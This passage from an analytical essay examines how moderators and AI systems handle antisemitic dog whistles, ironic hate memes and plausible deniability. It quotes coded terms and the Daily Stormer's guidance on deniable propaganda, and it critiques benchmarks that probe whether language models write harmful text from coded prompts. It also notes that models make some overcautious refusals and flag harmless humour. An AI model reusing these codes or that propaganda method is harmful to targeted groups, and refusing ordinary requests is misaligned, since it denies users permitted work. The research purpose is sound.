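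In Saul's scheme, both types can be intentional or unintentional. Witten's definition covers only the intentional ones, so it excludes cases where someone repeats a coded phrase without knowing the code. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Quaranto asks whether dog whistling requires intention, and observes that critics often infer a racist intention from the use of phrases like "law and order".

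That inference can easily go wrong. In 2012 Jeremy Corbyn, later leader of Britain's Labour Party, tweeted support for an artist whose mural was facing removal. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic anti-Jewish image. Saul at first thought that Corbyn must have recognised it, but became unsure after finding that many British friends saw nothing antisemitic in the mural, even when Saul pointed it out. It therefore seems safer for moderators to judge separately whether a post contains a coded message and whether the poster knew it did.

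### What kind of person says "cosmopolitan"

In *Signaling without Saying*, the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready argue that dog whistles mainly carry social meaning, as an accent does, and that neither theories of slurs nor standard theories of insinuation explain them. They adapt signalling games, which are mathematical models of how people choose words partly to show who they are. In these games, listeners have beliefs about which sorts of people use which words, so hearing a word makes them more confident that the speaker is that sort of person. Outsiders learn nothing about the speaker from a coded word because, unlike the in-group, they don't know which sort of person uses it.

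McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*, distinguishes two types of dog whistle. An "identifying" dog whistle only signals that the speaker has a certain persona. An "enriching" one adds a further message, which listeners get because they recognise the persona. McCready also objects that earlier accounts, including Saul's, leave out the role of convention. The in-group must already share the habit of using the word this way, since nobody could work out the code from the conversation alone.

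The word "cosmopolitan" is a good test of these accounts. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". To many people the word means "worldly", and to a few it means "Jewish". The sentence fits Witten's definition if the speaker chose the word for its double meaning. If the speaker copied the phrase from someone else's post without intending the second meaning, the sentence doesn't fit the definition, even though antisemites hear the same message.

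Henderson and McCready's approach handles the copied phrase better. An antisemite who hears it takes the speaker for a fellow antisemite, and then understands the sentence as an attack on Jews, even if he is wrong about the speaker. The approach also explains why the word sounds harmless in a travel magazine, where nothing suggests that the writer is an antisemite.

If a meme's meaning depends on who seems to be speaking, though, a moderator ought to look at the account's other posts. Those may well be the best evidence, but the moderator then risks judging the person instead of the meme. A known extremist would lose an account over a post that a newcomer with no history could make without penalty.

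No theory establishes exactly what the code means, either. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes "cosmopolitan" as a way to denigrate a multicultural and intellectual society, and treats the cocktail as the harmless meaning. A model that answered "multicultural elites" would be right by that description but arguably wrong by the one Mendelsohn and colleagues give.

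### From closed forum to mainstream feed

Extremist slang often starts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) follows four examples from 4chan and other fringe forums. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, and its data come from a larger ISD study of roughly 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms.

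Some of the examples spread much further than others. Antisemitic compound slurs with a homophobic suffix stayed mostly on 4chan, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of their uses. Benzoni argues that they didn't spread because nobody could pass them off as harmless. "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, was used steadily on forums for years. Its use on X jumped from October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, while its use on 4chan stayed largely flat.

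The term "goyslop" comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken non-Jews. "Goy" is the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. Until the end of 2023, the term appeared almost only on forums. In late 2025 its use rose sharply on X, and to a lesser extent on other platforms, partly through health and wellness creators. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months. Some people still use it to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others use it to disparage processed food, or even reality TV, with little idea of its origin. A candidate for governor of Florida used it about school meals. When reporters pressed him, he claimed ignorance and then said it was funny.

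The suffix "-maxxing" has moved in both directions between extremist and ordinary use. It comes from misogynist forums, where "looksmaxxing" meant improving one's appearance, and it now means optimising almost anything. Because it has become ordinary, extremists can use it again, and they attach it to words about Jews or the Holocaust.

Benzoni thinks people active on both 4chan and X carry the terms across. This is plausible, but the published graphs count posts over time and don't follow individual users. The flat line for "gorillion" on 4chan would also fit another explanation, that people on X already knew the word and the war gave them a reason to use it.

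Newcomers can also learn codes directly from other users. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, by Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, examines the comments under one *Daily Mail* TikTok video that had 70 million views. The comments included coded numbers and emojis, and some users explained to others how to use them correctly. One comment section can't show how common such lessons are, only that they happen in front of a mainstream audience.

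TikTok's algorithm depends more on what viewers watch than on whom they follow, so a coded joke in a popular format can reach people who would never follow an extremist account. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) collected 20,965 posts through 34 hashtags and classified a sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% of the sample was unambiguously antisemitic, and another 19% could be read as antisemitic but was not explicit.

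The ambiguous posts also got more views. The top quarter of explicit posts each had at least about 16,500 views, while the top quarter of ambiguous posts each had more than 27,000. Ambiguity may not have caused the difference, because three percent of the sample is only about 70 posts and TikTok may have removed some popular explicit posts before the researchers could collect them. VOX-Pol also warns that the sample isn't representative and can't be used to estimate how common antisemitism is on TikTok.

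### Why word lists catch the innocent

A code has two kinds of cover: outsiders don't know its hidden meaning, and hateful users can hide among people who use the word innocently. As the code spreads, it loses the first kind, because journalists explain it and monitoring groups add it to their lists. But the number of innocent users grows, so Benzoni is right to argue that terms become *more* deniable as they spread.

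*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes the rise and decline of a dog whistle in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how reliably the in-group picks up the message, and specificity is how reliably outsiders don't. Publicity mainly damages specificity. The paper treats deniability as another factor, which needn't fall at the same rate as specificity.

VOX-Pol reports that in February 2026 a local politician for Germany's far-right AfD shared a video asking whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood. The phrase alludes to Hitler, and a juice-box emoji, a documented code for Jews, accompanied the word "elite". Enough people knew the codes to cause national outrage. But the politician said she hadn't recognised any of them, and the fact that others knew them didn't prove that she did.

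Mendelberg's findings suggest that covert dog whistles stop working once people talk about them. Publicly explaining something like the Horton advertisement may therefore be a remedy, but explaining "goyslop" mostly teaches the word to more people.

A coded term usually gets onto a word list after it has become popular, when there is more hate to remove but a filter for the term is less accurate. Suppose that 1,000 posts a month contain a term while it is confined to a forum, and 900 of them are hateful. A filter that removed them all would be right 90% of the time. Later the term becomes popular, and 100,000 posts a month contain it, of which 5,000 are hateful. There is now over five times as much hate to remove, but 95% of the filter's removals would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but ISD also found that many keyword matches were irrelevant. Its researchers had developed roughly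 1,000 keywords over several years, and only 30–50% of the posts that matched them were relevant. The list included plain slurs, so the rate for its ambiguous terms was probably lower.

Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, also finds that mainstream users often take up terms from 4chan with different meanings. Some coded terms are also unavoidable in ordinary writing. Neo-Nazis use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but the number can also be a year of birth. George Soros's name is a common anti-Jewish dog whistle, but people also need to use it to discuss him. ADL's *Coded Hate*, a guide to such codes from an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, warns that many uses are probably benign. It advises against treating a phrase or number as hateful without a clear extremist connection.

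Benzoni doubts that AI will help much, because systems that compare meanings will place a word like "goyslop" next to ordinary talk about food. The worry is reasonable, but the article doesn't test it. ISD itself used a language model to sort the keyword matches, and the model's F1 of 0.87 against hand-labelled samples is some evidence against the worry. Much of that score may come from open slurs, but a model that reads the whole post is still more useful than keywords alone.

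### Three tasks for a machine

Researchers have set models three different tasks with dog whistles, and success at one doesn't imply success at another.

The oldest task is explaining a known code. In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues published a glossary of over 300 dog whistles, with background and examples for each, and tested whether GPT-3 (2020) could identify them and their meanings. The results varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group it targeted. According to *IYKYK* (2025), a later study of extremist language, GPT-3 did better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of "dogwhistle". Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that toxicity detectors missed harmful content containing dog whistles. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so these results are out of date, but much later work builds on the glossary.

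"Cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish", but it usually means something else, so a moderator who knows the code still has to tell coded uses from plain ones. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used language models to do this and published 16,550 examples that the model labeled as coded with high confidence. The examples come from formal and informal sources, including the Congressional Record and Reddit posts.

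This task is the closest to moderation, but the collection is a weak test of it. Sasse and colleagues, who reused the Reddit posts, report that GPT-4 had identified the dog whistle in each. A new model's score against these labels therefore measures its agreement with GPT-4, which may have misjudged some posts. Selecting for high confidence also tends to leave out borderline posts, where a poster's innocent explanation matters most.

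The third task is to find codes that nobody has listed. Sasse and colleagues call it FETCH!, and presented it in 2025. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. There are three collections:

| Source | Posts | Known dog whistles present |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, every post with a coded term | 16,000 | 298 |
| Gab, a far-right alternative to Twitter | about 300,000 | 77 |
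| Twitter, 2017–2022 | 7 million | 177 |

The main score is F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R, to spare human reviewers from checking long lists of false leads:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

One of the older methods represents each word by the words that appear near it, then looks for the words most similar to the known codes. Its best result on Reddit had 5.5% precision and 8.4% recall, for an F0.5 of 5.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 18 suggestions to find each real code, and the suggestions would still leave out more than 90% of the codes. On Gab and Twitter, the method scored no more than 2.5%.

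Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, compares whole posts. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the post closest in meaning. A small language model can then list the dog whistles in these matches, or software can filter the matches and extract keywords. This raised F0.5 by 2 to 20 points, depending on the collection, but the starting scores were so low that even the largest gain leaves a reviewer with many false leads.

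One version of EarShot first discards every post that a hate speech classifier labels harmless. That seems risky, because Mendelsohn and colleagues found that coded content escapes toxicity detection.

A more basic problem with FETCH! is that its correct answers come from existing lists, so a system that discovers a new code loses points for it. A language model may also score well because the glossary was in its training data. The benchmark usefully tests whether a system recovers codes that experts already know, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether the system can find new ones. The "realistic" Twitter collection is also not very realistic, because Sasse and colleagues filled a seventh of it with tweets that contain a listed term, whether or not the writer meant it as a code.

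Newer models still face a trade-off between missing codes and seeing codes that aren't there. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested five of them on coded complaints about food and service in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) caught the most codes but raised more false alarms, while the small Qwen2.5-7B (2024) had the highest precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) had the best balance. A model that over-detects hidden meanings in restaurant reviews would presumably do the same when checking for hate speech, though the two kinds of content are very different.

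### DogBench and the fourfold gap

In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when a prompt contains a dog whistle. Their benchmark, DogBench, has 50 templates, such as requests for a joke, a speech or a short story about a given term. They filled the templates with terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary to make 11,150 prompts. For comparison, they put openly offensive terms into the same templates. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), judged the replies.

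Across ten models, 16.7% of the replies to dog whistles were harmful, against 3.8% of the replies to explicit terms. (The rates for the individual models actually average 17.4% for dog whistles.) Six of the ten show the range:

| Model | Explicit terms | Dog whistles | Dog whistles, humour | Dog whistles, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (2024) | 2.5% | 11.8% | 19.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 1.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
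| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 2.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 3.4% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 4.2% | 23.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 7.9% | 24.6% | 35.0% | 25.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to react to openly offensive words but leaves them unable to recognize coded ones. That may be true, but the fourfold gap is poor evidence for it because the researchers scored the two sets of replies differently.

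For dog whistles, the judge could mark a reply as implicitly or explicitly harmful, and both counted as failures. For explicit terms, Liu and colleagues describe a scale on which only explicit harm counts as a failure. The judge also received the hidden meaning of every dog whistle and had to use it to interpret the reply, but it received no such help with explicit terms.

Nearly all of the failures with dog whistles were implicit. Only 0.33% of the replies were explicitly harmful, less than a tenth of the 3.8% for explicit terms. Counting only explicit harm would reverse the gap, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the judge's instructions for explicit terms also covered replies that justify or "normalize" harmful attitudes. The 3.8% may therefore include some fairly subtle replies. Judging both kinds of terms on the same scale could give a gap much smaller than fourfold, or none.

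The prompts are an even bigger problem because the list of dog whistles includes "school choice", "public school", "property rights" and "Federal Reserve". A request for an editorial in favour of public schools almost always has no hidden meaning. If the model writes one, a judge that has been given a hidden meaning for the term may still find that the editorial normalises something hateful. This error is much less likely with the explicit terms. Liu and colleagues checked 500 of the judge's scores against human judgments and found 92.6% agreement. That supports the scoring, but a person who applies the same rule to the same editorial will make the same mistake.

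A third set of prompts, with ordinary phrases that appear on no list of dog whistles, would have helped a lot. If the judge found harm in 10% of the replies to those prompts, most of the gap would disappear. The benchmark also counts every refusal as safe, so a model that declined to write about public schools would improve its score. Models refused 39% of the role-play prompts with dog whistles and 24% of the humour prompts, and some of those refusals were probably overcautious.

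The results also seem to come from far fewer terms than the benchmark contains. Only one opinion template is neutral, and the ten models' harm rates on it with dog whistles are all 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which correspond to zero, one or two out of 36 terms. The full benchmark has 223 dog whistles. The percentages for explicit terms fit a sample of 35, out of 118 in the full set. With so few terms, the average depends heavily on which ones Liu and colleagues used.

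The finding about humour is better supported, because it compares dog whistles only with other dog whistles. Humour prompts had the highest average harm rate, 21.5%, against 11.8% to 17.8% for other kinds of prompt. Explicit terms show the same pattern, with 9.6% for humour and at most 2.4% elsewhere. This suggests that models are less cautious when someone asks for a joke. The effect is not quite as consistent as Liu and colleagues say, since GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B (2024) all did worse with dog whistles in role-play than in humour. The first two are the only closed models in the test.

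Prompts that favoured the term led to harm more often (21.3%) than prompts that opposed it (13.5%). This difference is hard to interpret because the list includes terms that hateful writing usually attacks, such as "multiculturalism" and "George Soros", and for those terms the dangerous prompts are the ones that oppose them.

DogBench measures what models write, which is a different skill from detection. A model could recognise the code in a meme and still write a nasty joke on request, or write nothing harmful because it missed the code. The template closest to a moderator's task asks the model to explain a term's implicit meaning. Six of the ten models never gave a harmful answer to it, but the judge scored only whether the explanation was harmful, not whether it was correct.

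## Irony that hides sincere hate

A dog whistle works because outsiders don't know the code. Irony can protect a hateful meme even from people who understand every part of it, because they may still be unsure whether the poster means it.

### Echo and pretence

Suppose a forecaster promises sunshine, it pours, and a soaked walker says "lovely weather". Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, compares two explanations of such remarks. According to the echoic theory, the walker repeats someone else's thought, here the forecaster's, and tacitly rejects it. According to the pretence theory, she pretends to praise the weather and expects listeners to see through the act and notice the mockery.

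A moderator could use either theory to examine a meme that repeats a racist claim. Under the echoic theory, the moderator would ask whose claim it is and what shows that the poster rejects it. Under the pretence theory, the moderator would ask what sort of person the poster is pretending to be and whether viewers could tell. Under both theories, the irony works only if the audience can recognise the mocking attitude.

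In layered irony, the audience can't tell whether the speaker mocks a hateful view or holds it. Someone who posts a cartoon frog in a Nazi uniform may be ridiculing neo-Nazis, mocking people who think a cartoon frog is a Nazi symbol, or may admire the Nazis and enjoy the frog. A neo-Nazi who posts the meme to mock critics for being easily shocked can truthfully call it ironic, since the irony was aimed at the critics. Asking which view the poster rejects is therefore more useful than asking whether the post was ironic.

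Satire needs a target that the audience can recognise. The satirical newspaper The Onion often publishes stories with sexist or racist content, but an LSE blog post argues that the newspaper's ironic distance from that content makes the stories effective social commentary.

Dark humour may not target a group or make any hateful claim. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed people one of two clips by the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. In one he jokes about babies on planes and the 9/11 attacks, and in the other he says he doesn't believe his girlfriend was raped. Viewers found the clips about equally inappropriate (3.15 and 3.16 out of 5), but they rated the rape joke 3.39 for sexism and the plane joke only 1.80. People can evidently find a joke tasteless without thinking it attacks a group. An essay in Arts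 & Opinion similarly distinguishes racial humour, meaning any humour about race, from the narrower category of racist humour. This distinction is harder to apply because much racial humour uses stereotypes too.

### Poe's law

In 2005 Nathan Poe, a user of a Christian discussion forum, wrote that any parody of a creationist will fool someone unless it comes with a wink or another obvious sign of humour. Internet users now call this Poe's law and apply it to parodies of any extreme view. They also use the term when a sincere extremist sounds like a parody.

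Poe's law is an adage, and it predicts only that a parody will fool at least one person. A moderator can often see context that a reader of a single post can't, such as the account's other posts and the replies. Poe was also thinking of parodists who want people to get the joke. A winking smiley helps them, but it doesn't help a moderator much, because a sincere racist can add one too.

### Pepe the Frog

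Pepe first appeared in 2005 in *Boy's Club*, a comic by Matt Furie, with no racist meaning. Internet users turned him into a meme and put him in many situations. According to ADL's *Pepe the Frog*, some racist versions were bound to follow once the meme spread on 4chan and similar sites, where many users delight in making racist memes. Around the 2016 American election, the alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement that was strongest online, adopted Pepe. Its activists used racist versions as in-jokes and to harass or shock people, and some sent them to journalists. ADL then judged these versions established enough to add Pepe to its database of hate symbols.

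It's hard to say when racist Pepe memes became sincere. Prospect's *Is Pepe the Frog really a hate symbol* quotes an anonymous white nationalist who told The Daily Beast that there had been a deliberate campaign to mix Pepe with Nazi propaganda. But an anonymous activist has good reason to exaggerate, and the claim could be a prank. Harassment is easier to judge, since a journalist who is sent a racist Pepe meme is being harassed whether or not the sender is sincere.

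ADL still reports that most uses of Pepe are not bigoted, and it joined Furie in a campaign to reclaim him. It tells readers to look for bigotry in the meme itself or in the words and symbols around it. The list is still useful because reviewers can learn from the entry that an image of Pepe may need a second look, although Prospect argues that the list has no value if context decides everything. But a filter that removed every image of Pepe because he is on the list would mostly remove harmless images.

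### The OK hand sign

The OK sign was a harmless gesture that became a hate symbol through a hoax. BuzzFeed News' *The Trump Internet Keeps Making Fake Hate Symbols* describes "Operation O-KKK", which 4chan users discussed in February 2017. They falsely claimed that the fingers formed "wp", for "white power". ADL explains that they hoped the media and liberals would overreact by condemning an ordinary gesture. When journalists reported the claim, pro-Trump trolls treated the reports as proof that the media would believe anything.

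ADL initially published a rebuttal, *No, the OK Gesture Is Not a Hate Symbol*. White supremacists were already using the sign, but many Trump supporters were too, so ADL advised readers to infer white supremacy only when there were other clear indicators of it.

By 2019 some white supremacists were using the OK sign sincerely. CBS News' *'OK' Hand Gesture Is Now Considered A Hate Symbol, The ADL Says* quotes ADL as saying that they had "abandoned the ironic or satiric intent behind the original trolling campaign". Bellingcat's *OK symbol*, an entry in a guide for people who monitor extremism, gives the example of the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and made the sign after his arrest. ADL added the gesture to its database of hate symbols that year, but Oren Segal, who directed its Center on Extremism, said that "context is always key" in WHYY's *The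 ‘OK’ hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate*.

A moderator who removed photographs of the OK hand sign in 2017 would have done what the 4chan hoaxers wanted. By 2019, some people were using the sign to express sincere racism, and a moderator who dismissed every complaint as part of the hoax would have missed them. The hoax also gave these people an excuse, since they could say "It's a 4chan joke." That is true of how the sign got its racist meaning, but it doesn't show what a particular person meant by it.

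Context matters even more for the OK sign than for Pepe, because a hateful OK sign looks exactly like a friendly one, whereas a racist Pepe often contains something visibly racist. Even the swastika needs context, since it remains a symbol of good fortune in Asia, as ADL notes in a comment that the Oversight Board (2025) published. In the same comment, ADL warns against snap judgments about runes and other pagan symbols.

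### Ambiguity by design

Outsiders rarely see whether a publisher chose ambiguity on purpose, but HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* made public a 17-page style guide that shows one doing so. The guide was for writers at The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin, and its stated goal is "to spread the message of nationalism and anti-Semitism to the masses". Its instruction on tone is "The unindoctrinated should not be able to tell if we are joking or not." Anglin then admits that the irony is a ploy and that he really wants to gas Jews.

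The guide also treats humour as a way to make the message easier to accept, besides making it deniable. Anglin compares wrapping the message in jokes and familiar memes to adding cherry flavour to children's medicine. Readers may know that a joke is racist and still find it easier to take than a rant.

The document is strong evidence of what Anglin wanted, but it doesn't show that the method worked. HuffPost goes further and tells readers that "they always, always do" mean it. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who writes for The Daily Stormer, but a poor one about a teenager who reposts a meme without knowing where it came from. A moderator who assumed it of everyone would remove a lot of clumsy jokes.

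Similar ambiguity can arise without a central plan. VOX-Pol's September 2026 study of TikTok found that #Agartha, named after a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth, was the most prominent hashtag in its collection since autumn 2025. The videos feature SS uniforms, Nazi flying saucers and AI-generated maps, usually for comic effect. Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, who wrote the study, call irony the "engine" of the trend and not a disguise for its ideology. They think the pleasure comes from inventing ever more absurd variations that outsiders can't understand. This is plausible, but the posts alone can't show what their makers enjoyed.

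Not every Agartha video is openly antisemitic. One post shows a road sign with the distances to Auschwitz, Valhalla and Agartha, next to the number 271. The number stands for 271,000, a figure from a historical document that compiles death certificates from some of the concentration camps. The memes present it as the total number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which was about six million. A post with a similar road sign was among those that drew millions of views. Anglin used jokes to hide what he believed, but someone who copies the road sign may spread Holocaust denial without believing it.

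### "It was only a joke"

A post can be a joke and an attack at the same time, so a poster's claim that "it was only a joke" may well be true without ruling out an attack. An article in The Conversation explains that a joke that makes fun of a group carries an explicit hostile message and a conflicting implicit one, that the hostility doesn't count because the speaker didn't mean it. Saying "only a joke" makes the implicit message explicit but doesn't remove the hostile one.

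The same post also reaches different audiences, who may react differently whatever the poster intended. One viewer may laugh at the Agartha road sign because a hollow earth is absurd. A Holocaust denier may see the number and recognise a fellow believer, while a Jewish viewer may see someone mocking murdered relatives.

If a bigot's approval were enough to condemn a joke, satire would often be condemned too. Coolidge points out in *Subversive or sexist* that people can mistake jokes meant to challenge sexist beliefs for disparaging ones, because the subject is so sensitive. A sexist who makes that mistake may enjoy the joke because it seems to support their beliefs. So a moderator can't decide whether a joke is hateful just by asking whether the poster was joking, or by finding an audience that took it as an endorsement. The content of the joke matters too, especially whether it gives viewers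 any reason to think that the poster rejects the hateful view.

### Whether jokes release prejudice

The psychologist Thomas Ford argues that jokes at a group's expense can have effects that serious statements don't. According to his prejudiced norm theory, such a joke puts listeners in a playful, uncritical frame of mind. If they go along with it, they take it as a sign that prejudice is acceptable in this company. People who are already prejudiced then feel free to act on it "without the fear of disapproval of their peers", Ford says in Newswise's *Sexist Humor No Laughing Matter, Researcher Says*. The theory doesn't predict that a joke will make a tolerant person prejudiced.

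In a 2008 experiment, Ford's group had people read sexist jokes, serious sexist statements or neutral jokes, then asked how much they would give to a women's organisation. Discover's *NCBI ROFL* reprints the summary, which reports that participants' hostile sexism predicted the size of the donation only after they read the sexist jokes. *Sexist Humor and Willingness to Discrimination against Women* (Fitzgerald, 2006), a thesis that Ford supervised, describes the same pattern and reports no such link for donations to a men's organisation, which makes it less likely that the sexist participants were simply stingy. *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues, 2013) found that sexist humour also led men high in hostile sexism to express more support for the existing position of men and women.

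The statistical question in these experiments, somewhat simplified, is whether d differs from zero in

outcome = a + b × prejudice + c × jokes + d × (prejudice × jokes).

Here c is the effect of the jokes on someone with average prejudice, and d shows how far the jokes strengthen the link between prejudice and behaviour. Ford's theory is about d. His group later ran three experiments with jokes about Muslims and gay men. The last two columns show the strength of the link on a standardised scale, where 0 means no link:

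| Jokes about | People | Outcome | Link after these jokes | Link after neutral jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 101 | How bad people would feel about discriminating against a Muslim employee | −0.63 | −0.07 |
| Muslims | 205 | Privileges granted to imaginary Muslim prisoners | −0.68 | −0.36 |
| Gay men | 162 | Budget cuts for a gay student organisation | 0.61 | 0.10 |

In all three, prejudice mattered more after the disparaging jokes. The first experiment also included serious anti-Muslim statements, after which the link with prejudice was weak (−0.17). Jokes about terrorists and racists didn't increase discrimination against those groups, which Ford's group attributes to society already approving of contempt for them. In Chile, Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford found that after reading jokes about gay men, people considered prejudice against them more acceptable (*The effect of disparagement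 humor on the acceptability of prejudice*).

These effects are fairly large, but the experiments were small, with roughly 30 people in each condition. The budget result barely reached significance (p = 0.05). The first experiment also didn't clearly show that the jokes changed what people thought others would tolerate, a step the theory depends on.

One related finding has failed to replicate. In 2013 Thomae and Viki reported that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more willing to commit rape in imagined scenarios. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated the study in two preregistered experiments with a total of 530 men. The original study, with 107 participants, had found an effect size (d) of 0.09. The replications found effects of −0.12 and −0.04, opposite to the predicted direction. The three studies together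 gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning the data were about 25 times as likely if the jokes had no such effect as if they had one.

The replications had no attention checks, and participants rated even the control jokes as moderately sexist, which could have hidden a real effect. They also didn't repeat Ford's experiments on donations or budget cuts. But they are larger and better controlled than the studies in the table, so Ford's experiments need similar replications before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

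In a further test with 384 people, Weber and colleagues found that the sexist clip did not increase benevolent sexism (patronising attitudes that sound positive). They don't consider this strong evidence for or against the theory, partly because they didn't measure hostile sexism. Other evidence is scarce. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao (2026) reviewed 34 experiments on humour in the media and found seven on disparaging humour and only two that used Ford's theory.

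On balance, jokes may well loosen the restraint of people who are already prejudiced, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of these experiments tested whether ironic memes recruit anyone to an extremist movement. (In the DogBench tests, language models also gave harmful replies to dog whistles most often when the prompt asked for humour, but that is no evidence about people.)

### The case for leaving offensive jokes alone

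The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously* that humour is morally wrong less often, and often less seriously, than people think. Ford's own results give this view some support, since the disparaging jokes in the experiments on prisoners and budget cuts had no significant effect on discrimination overall. Most offensive jokes also seem very likely to recruit nobody, because many people hear them but few become extremists.

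Joking about taboos can also be valuable. Relief theories of humour, which Miczo and Zhao summarise, treat laughter as a way to release tension and inhibitions, and modern versions include humour that helps people cope. A nurse's joke about death may sound cruel to outsiders but help the nurse get through a shift. Removing everything that sounds cruel would delete such jokes too. AI models already flag some harmless humour by mistake.

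But even if recruitment is very rare, it may be worth the effort for someone like Anglin, who can reach a large audience at almost no cost. Jokes can also hurt people without recruiting anyone. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, women who had watched the sexist clip were less interested in a leadership role than men who had watched it, while women and men who had watched the other clip showed no such gap. The effect was small, and the difference between women who had watched the sexist clip and women who had watched the other one narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

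How funny a joke is doesn't help much in deciding whether to remove it. The funnier viewers found Jeselnik's clips, the less sexist they rated them (a correlation of −0.30). People may laugh more at jokes they consider harmless, or amusement may make them more lenient, and a reviewer who laughs at a meme can't easily tell which has happened.

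## What an innocent explanation is worth as evidence

When a poster says a meme was a joke, the moderator may learn very little, because someone who meant it hatefully would often say the same. The explanation is useful evidence only if innocent posters are more likely than hateful ones to offer it, or if the moderator can check it.

### Plausible denials and merely possible ones

The phrase "plausible deniability" comes from spying. A 1948 US National Security Council paper defined covert operations partly by the government's ability to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them", as Camp notes in *Just saying, just kidding*. Philosophers now also use the phrase when someone hints at something and can later deny having meant it.

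Hinting can be a rational choice, as Pinker, Nowak and Lee show in *The logic of indirect speech* with the example of a driver who has run a red light. The driver doesn't know whether the police officer is honest. He can accept the ticket, openly offer a bribe, or hint at one by asking whether they could settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the bribe either way. An honest officer will arrest a driver who makes an open offer but only write a ticket for one who hints, because the hint wouldn't prove bribery in court. If a share q of officers are honest, and the bribe, the ticket and the arrest cost the driver b, t and a, his expected cost is:

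- t if he accepts the ticket
- qt + (1 − q)b if he hints
- qa + (1 − q)b if he makes an open offer

Suppose half of the officers are honest, the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200 and an arrest costs the driver $5,000. On these invented figures, accepting the ticket costs $200, an open offer costs $2,525 on average, and a hint costs $125 on average.

The hint works because the honest officer needs stronger evidence than the corrupt one. Pinker and colleagues explain that some drivers make the same remark innocently, so an arrest could fail and get the officer into trouble. Coded memes work in a similar way. Sympathisers can enjoy a meme by guessing what it means, but a moderator who removes memes on a guess will sometimes remove an innocent person's post.

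Camp sets a fairly high standard for a plausible denial. A hearer must be able to reasonably reach another reading from the words, the conversation so far and some set of background assumptions, and the remark must be a sensible thing to say on that reading. If someone puts "globalist" over a photograph of a Jewish banker who has just criticised tariffs, trade policy is a plausible reading. If the banker has no connection with trade and the poster has enlarged the banker's nose, the poster may still have been thinking about tariffs, but that reading doesn't explain the picture.

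In private life, people often get away with a denial that is merely possible. Pinker and colleagues suggest that we treat an open statement as certain but even the most obvious hint as slightly uncertain, so we give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, cites a survey in which most people thought there was a 99% chance that a driver who hinted at a bribe was offering one.

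Sometimes nobody doubts what a coded message means. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, imagines two feuding professors who insult each other in polite code at a faculty meeting. Both understand the insults, but it would be bad manners for either to mention them. A moderator doesn't have to follow those manners and can ignore a denial that nothing else supports.

Formal rules can also protect people who hint at something obvious. In an American perjury case that both Camp and Berstler discuss, a lawyer asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered under oath that his company had once had one, which was true but hid that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that a literally true answer isn't perjury. A platform that banned only certain words would similarly protect users who avoided those words, however clear their meaning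 was.

In the first version of the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou's account, as Berstler sets it out, a speaker has deniability if the audience, after hearing the denial, doesn't *know* whether the accusation is true. This covers denials that nobody finds convincing. An estate agent suggests that a Black couple might be more comfortable in another neighbourhood, then denies that race had anything to do with it. The couple may find the denial outrageous and still not know that it is false. In the final version, a speaker has deniability with respect to a particular action if, given what the audience knows after the denial, it would be unreasonable to treat the accusation as grounds for that action. This fits moderation well, because the same denial might protect a poster from a ban but not from a second look by a reviewer.

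### Figleaves

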